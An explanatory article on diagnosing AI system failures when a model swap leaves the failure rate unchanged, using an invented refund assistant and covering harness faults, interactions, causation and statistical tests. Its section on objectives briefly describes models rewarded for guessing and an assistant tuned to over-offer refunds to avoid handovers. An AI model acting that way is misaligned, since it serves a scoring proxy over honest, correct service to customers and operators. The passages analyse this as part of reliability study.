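# What it shows when changing the AI model leaves the failure rate unchanged

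## The parts of an AI system and where a fault can lie

Companies often replace the AI model in a product because the supplier retires the old version, a newer one costs less, or the old one kept making mistakes. If the mistakes continue after the change, people tend to conclude that the model was not causing them, just as someone who changes a lamp's bulb and still gets no light suspects the wiring. This reasoning is more reliable for lamps, because a lamp has few parts and a new bulb rarely has the same defect as the old one. An AI system has more parts, and a replacement model can closely resemble the original.

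In an invented example, an online furniture retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but in 2% of refund chats the assistant offers a refund to someone whose 30 days have run out. The retailer replaces the model, the rate stays at 2%, and an engineer concludes that the model was not the cause. For the engineer to be right, at a minimum, the new model must lack whatever flaw the old one may have had, the 2% figure must be accurate both times, and the chats before and after must be comparable. Some other part of the system must also be able to produce wrong offers even when the model is sound.

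### The parts

Engineers who study dependable computing have standard terms for faults and their effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". If the assistant's memory holds the wrong deadline, the failure is the offer that reaches the customer, the error is the wrong deadline in memory, and the fault is whatever put it there. Many errors never lead to failures. For example, a date check before each message goes out would stop the offer. The paper also recognizes that a service can meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the wrong thing.

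The model is the trained component that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions. A fault in the assistant's model might be poor date arithmetic, where it miscounts the days across the end of a month even when given the correct policy and delivery date.

The harness is the software around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts developers assemble before a run, such as the prompt and tool descriptions, and reserve "harness" for the program that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) requires a harness to have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control,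 such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. If the retailer's harness fetches last year's policy page, which allowed refunds for 60 days, even a flawless model will wrongly offer refunds on day 45.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) represents an agent as H[M], a harness H around a model M. At each step, the harness turns the goal, past observations and stored memory into a context c. The model then draws an output from M(· | c), a probability distribution that depends on c. The harness processes that output and carries out whatever actions its rules permit. So if the harness leaves a fact out of c, such as a delivery date, no model can use it.

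Some faults arise from the combination of model and harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects. In 255 of them, or 8.4%, the failure required both a particular model response and a harness that mishandled it. In one case, a user connected a Flan-T5 model to LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and the program crashed because the toolkit could not parse the model's plain greeting. A different model or a more tolerant parser might have prevented the crash. Statisticians call an effect that depends on such a pairing an interaction. The paper also reports that users often proposed safeguards in the harness for these bugs, while developers sometimes attributed the bugs to the model.

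The objective is what people train, score or program a system to achieve, including the rules about which goal takes priority. Suppose the retailer scores its assistant by the share of chats that end without a handover to staff. Generous answers score well because a refund offer ends a chat quickly, while a refusal often leads to a request for a human. The objective may be set by a training target, by the score the retailer uses to choose between prompts, or by a sentence in the prompt. A goal stated in the prompt still counts as part of the objective, even though the harness delivers the prompt.

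The operating domain is the set of conditions the designers built the system to work in. The retailer built its assistant for its own stock. Later the retailer lets other sellers trade on the site, some with 14-day return periods, but the assistant keeps applying the 30-day period.

A fault can also lie in an organisational choice, which is a decision by the developer, operator or regulator about staffing, supervision, limits on use, testing or response to incidents. The retailer used to have two employees check refund offers before they went out. It moved them to other work, and nobody reads the inbox where complaints about wrong offers arrive.

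The fault can also lie outside the deployed system, in the test that produced the 2% figure. A reviewer who counts the 30 days from the order date, when the policy counts from delivery, will misjudge offers whichever model wrote them. De Macedo points out that an "evaluation harness", which runs a system against set tasks and measures the results, differs from an agent's harness despite the similar name.

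Any of these faults can appear in a report as the same failure, a refund offer that breaks the rules, so the failure rate alone does not distinguish them.

### Where the model ends and the objective begins

The model and the objective are the hardest parts to tell apart, because training builds the objective into the model. If the retailer tunes a model on past chats and rewards the ones that ended without a handover, the tendency to over-offer ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When judging a swap, though, the tendency's location matters less than whether it would come back in another model. The fault belongs to the objective if any model trained to do well on the same target would have it, and to the model if only some would.

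*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault of the objective. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would score zero and no supplier would ship it. The analysis does not depend on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, so a new architecture would not remove the incentive to guess.

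A model can also go wrong when the objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed trained systems that competently pursued an unintended goal although their designers had specified the correct one. Suppose the retailer rewards only correct offers, but a refund happened to be due in every training chat where the customer mentioned damage. The rule "damage means refund" fits those chats as well as the true rule does, and a model that learned it will go wrong on late claims for damaged goods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces such cases to a specification that leaves several goals open, and on that view they could be classed as faults in the objective. The recurrence rule classes them as faults in the model, because another model trained on the same target might learn the true rule, so changing the model could fix the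 fault.

A developer who can retrain the model can check whether a defect comes from a mismatch between the training setup and the real task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, reasoned that identically trained models should all share such a defect. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training. But models with equal scores on ordinary test data behaved differently under stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

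However, a fault that persists when the seed changes may lie in the data rather than the objective. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every copy trained on those photographs would probably learn to use the ink, but training on photographs without ink could fix the fault without changing the objective. So a developer has to vary the data as well as the seed. A company that rents its model from a supplier can usually only replace the whole model, which changes the seed, the data and perhaps the objective together, by amounts the company does not know.

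### Kinds of swap

The most common replacement is a new version from the same supplier. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Where the developers named the replacement, 68–74% stayed with the same supplier, 8% moved to another, and most of the rest added a second supplier. A new version has new weights, but the supplier may well have kept most of its data sources, training methods and targets. If the failure rate stays the same after this kind of swap, that is weaker evidence that the fault lies outside the model than it would be after any other kind.

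Switching to a model from a new supplier changes the training process, but perhaps not much of the training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models from three suppliers had memorised very similar passages of the same books. The amount memorised per book correlated at 0.90 or higher for every pair of models, which strongly suggests that the suppliers drew on overlapping sources. The suppliers' training goals can also overlap, since they compete on many of the same public tests.

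A new architecture, such as a different type of neural network, changes how the model computes. If the same team retrains on the same material, the data and the target don't change. The categories overlap, because a supplier may change the architecture between versions without announcing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same supplier or base architecture had more correlated errors, but that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and architectures differed.

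None of these swaps changes the harness, the operating domain or the organisation. A new supplier may have trained its model on a different target, but the retailer's rule about handovers stays the same.

The circumstances of a swap also affect what it can show. In a controlled swap, the experimenter changes the model and holds everything else fixed. Zhang and colleagues do this by giving every pairing of model and harness the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a controlled swap in a commercial system rather like the retailer's, a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. The service's old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was near retirement, so the team tested eleven possible replacements.

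Even there, holding everything else fixed took some judgment. The service needs its answers in XML, a structured text format, and the team dropped two candidates that could not produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt, and it became their main replacement. It would have looked like a bad model under the original prompt, but changing the prompt meant the comparison no longer isolated the model. Keeping the prompt fixed is the right choice for testing whether a model fails in this harness, while adapting it is right for testing whether the model can work in any harness.

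In a natural swap, a team changes the model in the course of business, and time, users and conditions change as well. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their migrations after the old model's official shutdown date, which is usually too late to run the two models side by side. Only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned an evaluation suite.

Suppose the retailer changes models in November. The old model failed in 2% of ordinary refund chats and in 10% of chats about gifts, where the buyer's dates differ from the recipient's. The new model halves both rates, to 1% and 5%. In October there were no gift chats, so the overall failure rate was 2%. In December a quarter of the chats are about gifts, so the overall rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The rate is unchanged because the increase in gift chats offsets the new model's improvement.

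### Levels of driving automation

Driving automation has formal terms for the operating domain and for the division of work between person and machine. They come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers intended it to function in, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. One feature might be designed to work only on freeways, in fair weather, with clear lane markings.

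The taxonomy has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it does both, while the driver supervises throughout, watching the road and responding to whatever the system misses. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, and that person must be ready. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, but it works only inside its domain. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

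These levels describe the intended roles, so someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The manufacturer chooses the level and domain of each feature, and the level affects who must keep the feature within its domain. At Levels 3 and 4 the system is supposed to permit engagement only within the domain, while at Level 2 SAE International leaves it to the driver to decide when engaging the feature is appropriate. A Level 2 feature may therefore be used on roads it was not designed for, and may keep failing there even after the model is changed.

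Vehicles with nobody on board can still depend on people. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, for example by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag. The system still does the driving, whereas in remote driving the person brakes and steers. If the person assisting is wrong, a new model will not correct the mistake, though a better model might not have needed help.

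## What follows from an unchanged failure rate and what does not

The furniture retailer's engineer saw wrong refund offers stay at 2% after a model swap and concluded that the model was not the cause. Part of this reasoning is sound. If only the model changed, and the rate really stayed the same, then switching to this model in this system was not enough to remove the failures. The retailer needs to make another change, either instead of the swap or in addition to it.

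If the failure rate stays at 2% after the swap, either the old model had no flaw that was enough to produce many of the wrong offers, or one of the following conditions failed. The new model must have neither the old flaw nor another that does as much damage. The two measurements must be accurate and comparable. No other fault can be enough to produce the same wrong offers, and nothing else can have got worse at the time of the swap. So the unchanged rate is some evidence for the engineer's view, but how much depends on how sure the engineer can be that these conditions hold.

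An unchanged failure rate also doesn't show that both models fail in the same chats. If the old model makes wrong offers in 20 of 1,000 chats and the new model makes them in 20 different ones, the rate is 2% both times, but the choice of model decided whether the customer got a wrong offer in each of those 40 chats. To detect this, the retailer would have to run both models on the same chats and compare the results one by one, allowing for the possibility that a single model gives different answers on different runs.

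### When the causes are separate

Suppose a task can fail because of the model, with probability m, or because of something else in the system, with probability e. If the two are independent, the task succeeds with probability (1 − m)(1 − e), so the failure rate is 1 − (1 − m)(1 − e).

If m is 0.02 and e is 0.20, the failure rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.216. A new model that halves m to 0.01 lowers the failure rate to 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.208. The supplier can truthfully advertise half as many model errors, but the company using the model sees failures fall only from 216 to 208 per 1,000 tasks. A test on a few hundred tasks would probably miss the difference.

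Out of 1,000 tasks, the old model gets about 20 wrong, and 4 of those would have failed anyway for another reason. The new model gets only 10 wrong, but 2 of the 10 tasks it newly gets right still fail for the other reason, so failures fall by only 8. In general, lowering the model's error rate from m to m′ cuts the failure rate by (m − m′)(1 − e), where e is the failure rate of the rest of the system. The more often the rest of the system fails, the less a better model reduces the total failure rate.

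In this system, even a flawless model would leave the failure rate at 20%, while fixing everything else and keeping the old model would reduce it to 2%. The company should therefore fix everything else first. But the unchanged failure rate doesn't show that the model has no faults, because once the other repairs are done, the same swap would halve the rate from 2% to 1%.

Real faults are often not independent. A long, confusing chat may cause faults in both the model and the harness. The two kinds of fault then occur on the same tasks more often, and a better model prevents fewer failures, or in the extreme case none.

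### When the causes overlap

Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 100 chats and 20 fail because the instructions are ambiguous: they give customers 30 days without saying whether to count from the order or the delivery. The old model would fail 12 of these 20 even with clear instructions, because it miscounts the days. The new model would fail none of them with clear instructions, but it cannot guess what the ambiguous ones mean. There are four possible combinations:

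| | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 failures | 12 failures |
| New model | 20 failures | 0 failures |

The retailer starts with the old model and ambiguous instructions. If it swaps the model first, it still has 20 failures, so the swap seems worthless. Clarifying the instructions then removes all 20. If it clarifies the instructions first, failures fall from 20 to 12, and the swap removes the remaining 12. Both orders end with no failures, but the swap gets credit for removing 0 failures in the first order and 12 in the second.

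Swapping the model removes no failures while the instructions are ambiguous and 12 once they are clear. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them is the interaction. The danger is assuming that the first figure still holds after the instructions are clarified. An engineer who tries the new model, sees no change, goes back to the cheaper old one and then clarifies the instructions will have 12 failures left. Having ruled out the model, the engineer will look elsewhere for the cause, even though the new model would now remove those failures.

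The Shapley value is a common way to settle on a single figure for each factor. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. Here the model's share is (0 + 12)/2 = 6 and the instructions' share is (20 + 8)/2 = 14. The method's main attraction is that the shares add up to the total, which here is 20 failures.

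The model's share is 6 because either fault alone would have caused a failure in 12 chats, and the average splits each of those chats evenly between the two faults. The 6 is therefore not a count of chats that failed because of the model, or a forecast of how many failures a swap will remove, which in this example is either none or 12. The share would also change if the retailer considered a different replacement model or added a third factor, such as the date check.

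A different system can have the same Shapley values. Suppose the new model with ambiguous instructions had 14 failures, the old model with clear instructions had 6, and the other two cells stayed the same. The model's share is again 6 and the instructions' share 14, but now swapping the model removes six failures whether it happens before or after the instructions are clarified. Someone who knows only the shares cannot tell whether swapping the model alone would help. The same caution applies to studies that divide the variation in agents' scores between models and harnesses.

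The Shapley value also gives equal shares in the opposite case, where a failure needs both faults at once. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that estimates what caused an agent's failure by changing one step and rerunning the agent from there many times. When a failure needs two bad steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each step looks fully responsible and the separate effects add up to about twice the total effect. In a simulated agent with this structure, the tool's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for a third. That division is fair, but the split would also be equal if either bad step were enough to cause the failure by itself, and then both steps would need correcting instead of just one.

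### Overdetermined failures

Lawyers and philosophers often use the but-for test for causes, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor. Each of the 12 chats in the overlap would still have failed with the new model, because the instructions were ambiguous, and would also have failed with the old model and clear instructions, because the old model miscounts the days. By the but-for test, then, neither fault caused the failure.

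Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. Their definition counts each match as a cause because it lets an investigator suppose that the other match was never lit, in which case the fire depends on the remaining one. The definition also limits which hypothetical situations the investigator may use, so that irrelevant events do not count as causes.

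On this definition, the old model is a cause of the failure in all 12 chats, because the outcome would have depended on the model if the instructions had been clear. The retailer compared the two models only under ambiguous instructions, where the model makes no difference.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises the definition so that an investigator may hold other factors at their actual values but not change them. If the instructions stay ambiguous, changing the model does nothing, so the two faults together are the cause and each is only part of it. The older definition gives the same result whether one match is enough or the fire needs both, whereas the newer one distinguishes the two cases. The newer definition also fits the retailer's situation, because the retailer has to repair both faults to save those chats.

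The order of events can matter too. Halpern repeats a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle, but most people would name only Suzy's throw as the cause. Similarly, if the ambiguous instructions lead the assistant to promise a refund before it has counted any days, its poor arithmetic plays no part in that failure. The failure counts in the table would be the same whichever fault came first, so the retailer would need a log of what the assistant did to learn which one caused a failure. The log would help explain a past complaint, but the retailer must still repair both faults to prevent future failures.

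There is no agreed definition of causation to settle harder cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls Halpern and Pearl's definitions by far the most influential, but notes dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right. He and Pearl also stress that a verdict depends on which factors the investigator chose to represent. If the retailer treats its instructions as fixed background, its analysis cannot identify them as a cause.

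### Testing every combination

The remedy for overlap is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. The retailer's example needs four tests. A model swap supplies two of them, and the other two run the old and new models with clear instructions. All four should use the same chats, and each needs several runs because results vary by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that in systems of several cooperating agents, a task regenerated in full after a repair may succeed because events unfolded differently, not because of the repair.

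*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests five components that developers often add to a language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, prompts for structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model evaluates its own work after each step. The experiment ran all 32 combinations with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Over ten repetitions, tools alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, while all five components together scored 0.177.

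Liu also tried some of the combinations with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. With tools only, switching to the larger model raised the score by 0.085, from 0.284 to 0.369. With tools and reflection, it raised the score by 0.229, from 0.212 to 0.441. Testing the switch in only one of these settings would therefore have given a poor estimate of its effect in the other. These four scores come from one run each on 100 questions, so the gains are rough estimates, but reflection's harm to the small model held up over the ten repetitions.

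Other results in the same experiment suggest that interactions are not always large. For the small model, adding up a separate effect for each component accounted for 92% of the variation across the 32 combinations, so testing components one at a time would have given a fair picture on average. But some components that lowered the score alone raised it in some combinations, and a team cannot know in advance whether its system has such a combination.

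The main argument against full factorial designs is the number of runs they require. Each additional two-way factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors need 32 and ten need 1,024. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, tested a procedure that finds bad messages between agents with fewer runs. They first correct each suspect message separately and rerun what follows. They then try pairs, skipping any that include a message whose correction fixed the failure by itself and any that the flow of messages rules out. In 90 simulated workflows, this found every smallest set of repairs with an average of 25 reruns, compared with 56 for trying all single corrections and pairs.

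A third of the workflows needed one particular repair, a third needed two repairs together, and a third could be fixed by either of two repairs. Testing repairs one at a time failed in every case that needed two together. Naming the two messages with the highest Shapley values worked in those cases but failed in the other two groups, because it always called for two repairs. The procedure that takes less computation relies on an accurate map of which messages influenced which. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links, it recovered the full answer in only about 55% of cases.

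### Repairing one component at a time

Researchers ran experiments of this kind before language-model agents existed. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned photographs using three trained components. A visual detector listed words for what the picture showed. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned those words into 500 likely captions without seeing the picture. A reranker then chose the caption that best fitted the picture.

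The team paid online workers to simulate a better version of each component, because building one would have taken a lot of work. The workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities. They marked the language model's captions that made no sense or read badly, and the system dropped them. They also picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The team fed each corrected output back into the system, let the remaining components run, and asked people to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

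| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but repairing the reranker helped more. Repairing the language model did little because most captions with bad language had other problems too. This is another case of overlap, where fixing a real fault in one component barely changes the total because other faults still spoil the same captions.

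When people corrected only the activities on the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence around the corrected word, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing the computer from the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it wrote about a person instead. Someone who judged the detector by these repairs alone might have decided that its word lists were fine.

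The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and repairing the components together gained 29.1, so in total the components interacted only a little. But the main results don't include repairs to pairs of components, so readers can't calculate Shapley values or tell which components depended on each other. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations for this reason. The complete set of repairs cost $1,850, mostly for human work that a language model might now do.

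A simulated repair estimates how much the system would gain if a component worked nearly perfectly, while a model swap measures the gain from one particular replacement. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the two differ greatly. The system estimated distances from a pair of camera images and passed them to a second model that detected cars. A new distance model had a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, yet the car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining. With perfect distances the score was 68.06, so errors in the distance estimates were severely limiting the system, even though a more accurate distance model had brought no gain.

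The likely reason is that the new distance model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The same swap also lowered one pedestrian detector's score from 34.42 to 27.64. When the team trained that detector only on people within 20 metres, the new model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The new model was already better for nearby pedestrians, but the detector could not use that improvement with its original training.

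### Tracing failures in agents

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) applied the same idea to agents that follow written directions through a visual environment. When a test had traced a failure to one capability, such as memory or planning, replacing that capability's output with the expected one fixed 81% to 97% of the cases. Fixing decisions worked more often than fixing perception, memory or planning, whose errors can spread through later steps.

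A component's own error rate may not reflect how much it contributes to the system's failures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of three automated research systems, found that the coordinating agent in Nvidia's AI-Q had one of the lowest error rates in that system, at 30.9%, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports originated with it.

Many studies skip the experiment and ask a person or a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of the record cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They want researchers to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

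Even restoring a saved point can go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. The omission did no harm here because the final scores never differed, but checking only those scores would have missed the differences in the runs.

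Test sets for these methods tend to leave out overlapping causes. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the Who&When Pro collection contains 12,326 failures that its makers produced by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed. Because each run would have succeeded without the error, the cause of each failure is reliably known, but no failure has a second cause that would have been enough by itself. A method could therefore do well on this collection and still miss overlapping causes, which make changing the model look useless.

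### Rival explanations

A swap can also leave the rate unchanged because another change cancels out a real improvement. Suppose the retailer still had staff checking refund offers. The old model drafts a wrong offer in 10% of chats and staff catch 80% of them, so 2% reach customers. The new model drafts a wrong offer in only 5% of chats, but staff see fewer mistakes, become less attentive and catch only 60%, so 2% still reach customers. If staff had kept checking as carefully as before, the rate would have fallen to 1%. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on people performing worse after the system they work with improves. Drivers may likewise watch the road less when driver assistance gets better.

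Averages over different kinds of task can also hide opposite changes. Zhang and colleagues used the averages for each model and each harness to predict how often each pairing would finish its runs properly, then compared the predictions with the actual rates. Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI was 17.6 percentage points below the prediction on a coding benchmark and 14.4 points above it on a long-context planning benchmark. Over all six benchmarks, its rate differed from the prediction by 0.1 points.

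When a failure rate stays the same after a model swap, the old model may indeed have had no relevant fault. The other explanations, several of which can hold at once, are:

- The new model has the same fault as the old one, or a different fault that causes about as many failures.
- The harness has a fault that is enough to cause the failures with either model.
- The objective is wrong, so any model that pursues it well will fail in the same way.
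- The test is wrong and counts correct results as failures, whichever model produced them.
- The system is working in conditions that its designers assumed it would not meet.
- An organisational choice, such as removing a human check, lets the failures through.
- The new model is better, but something else got worse, such as human supervision or the mix of tasks.
- The rate did change, but there is too little data to see it.

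## How to tell whether the rate is really unchanged

Changing the model may appear to have no effect because the test was too small to detect one. Suppose a company runs its old model on 200 tasks and its new model on 200 similar ones, and each fails 20. Both measured failure rates are 10%, but another 200 tasks would probably give slightly different rates. The standard error measures this chance variation. For the difference between the two rates, it is √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated tests, extends 1.96 standard errors each way. The true difference could therefore be up to about 6 points in either direction, enough for the new model to have cut failures by half or increased them by half.

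A significance test on these results would show no significant difference, which means only that the results would not be surprising if both models had the same true failure rate. They would also not be very surprising if the rates differed by 4 points.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If the new model halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a test with 200 tasks per model has slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which here takes about 430 tasks per model. Lower failure rates require larger tests. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% in wrong refund offers, the furniture retailer would need about 2,300 chats per model.

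Medical researchers have long mistaken inconclusive results for negative ones. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference its designers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

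### Showing that any change is too small to matter

No test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that they differ by less than a chosen margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure. The researcher first sets the margin at the smallest difference that would matter, then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Researchers normally use a 90% interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

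In the example with 200 tasks per model, the 90% interval is about plus or minus 4.9 points. The company can barely conclude that the rates are within 5 points of each other, and it can't conclude that they are within 2. It would need about 3,900 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points, assuming both true rates are 10%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed.

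The right margin depends on what the company wants to conclude. If the retailer's engineer wants to show that the new model prevented less than a quarter of the wrong offers, the margin is a quarter of 2%, or half a percentage point. That would take about 13,400 chats per model. The engineer should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick one that fits them. If the interval lies inside the margin but excludes zero, the rate did change, but by too little to matter.

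Published comparisons of AI models rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, performed as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. In 1,207 (71%), the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

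### Rerunning the same system

Results also vary because an AI agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A control rerun, which repeats the test with the same model, harness and tasks, shows how much results vary without a model swap.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a software project. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word or word fragment. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the configuration, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

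Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In theory the model then always chooses the most likely next fragment, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and a tiny difference can change which fragment ranks first. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 fragments, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

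The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same system will differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time. If a new model is 3 points better, a single run of it will still score no higher than a single run of the old one about 8% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

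More runs on the same 500 tasks give a more precise estimate of the failure rate for those tasks only. To know how its system will do on other tasks, a company needs a large enough sample of tasks, however many times it runs each one.

### Comparing the models task by task

Chance alone can change which tasks fail while the total barely changes. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its coding agent on one benchmark. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but 32.7% of the tasks were solved at least once, so different runs solved different tasks. A task whose outcome differs between two runs is a flip.

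Some flips happen even when the model answers questions without acting as an agent. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 25,282 questions, then ran the same command again. About 1.3% of the answers (roughly 330) flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points because the flips in each direction nearly cancelled.

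After a swap, then, a company should look at which tasks failed as well as how many. Suppose two models each fail 20 of the same 100 tasks. They might share all of those failures or none of them:

| | All failures shared | No failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 20 | 0 |
| Only the old model fails | 0 | 20 |
| Only the new model fails | 0 | 20 |
| Both models succeed | 80 | 60 |

If the models share all 20 failures, the company should look for a shared cause, such as missing information in the harness, a mistake in the test or a flaw that both models have. If they share none, the swap fixed 20 tasks and broke 20 others, and a fault that makes every model fail cannot explain any of the 40 failures.

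The company should rerun the old model before concluding that the choice of model decided those 40 outcomes. If the rerun also flips about 40 tasks, chance is enough to explain the flips. If it flips only 5, most of the 40 probably reflect real differences between the models. Liu and Han (2026) use reruns this way in *What Does a Harness Buy?* to judge the effect of changing a coding agent's harness.

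McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same table to judge whether the failure rates differ. It leaves out tasks that both models fail or both pass, because these give no evidence about which model is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the old model fails and c the number that only the new model fails. If the models are equally good overall, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements. For large samples, a common shortcut is to calculate (b − c)²/(b + c), which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when the rates are equal.

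Suppose the old model fails 20 of 200 tasks and the new one fails 10 of the same 200. If the old model also failed all 10 of those tasks, then b, the number of tasks only the old model failed, is 10, and c, the number only the new model failed, is 0. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so this is strong evidence of an improvement. If the models have no failures in common, b is 20 and c is 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. The failure rates are 10% and 5% in both cases, but only the first result is statistically significant.

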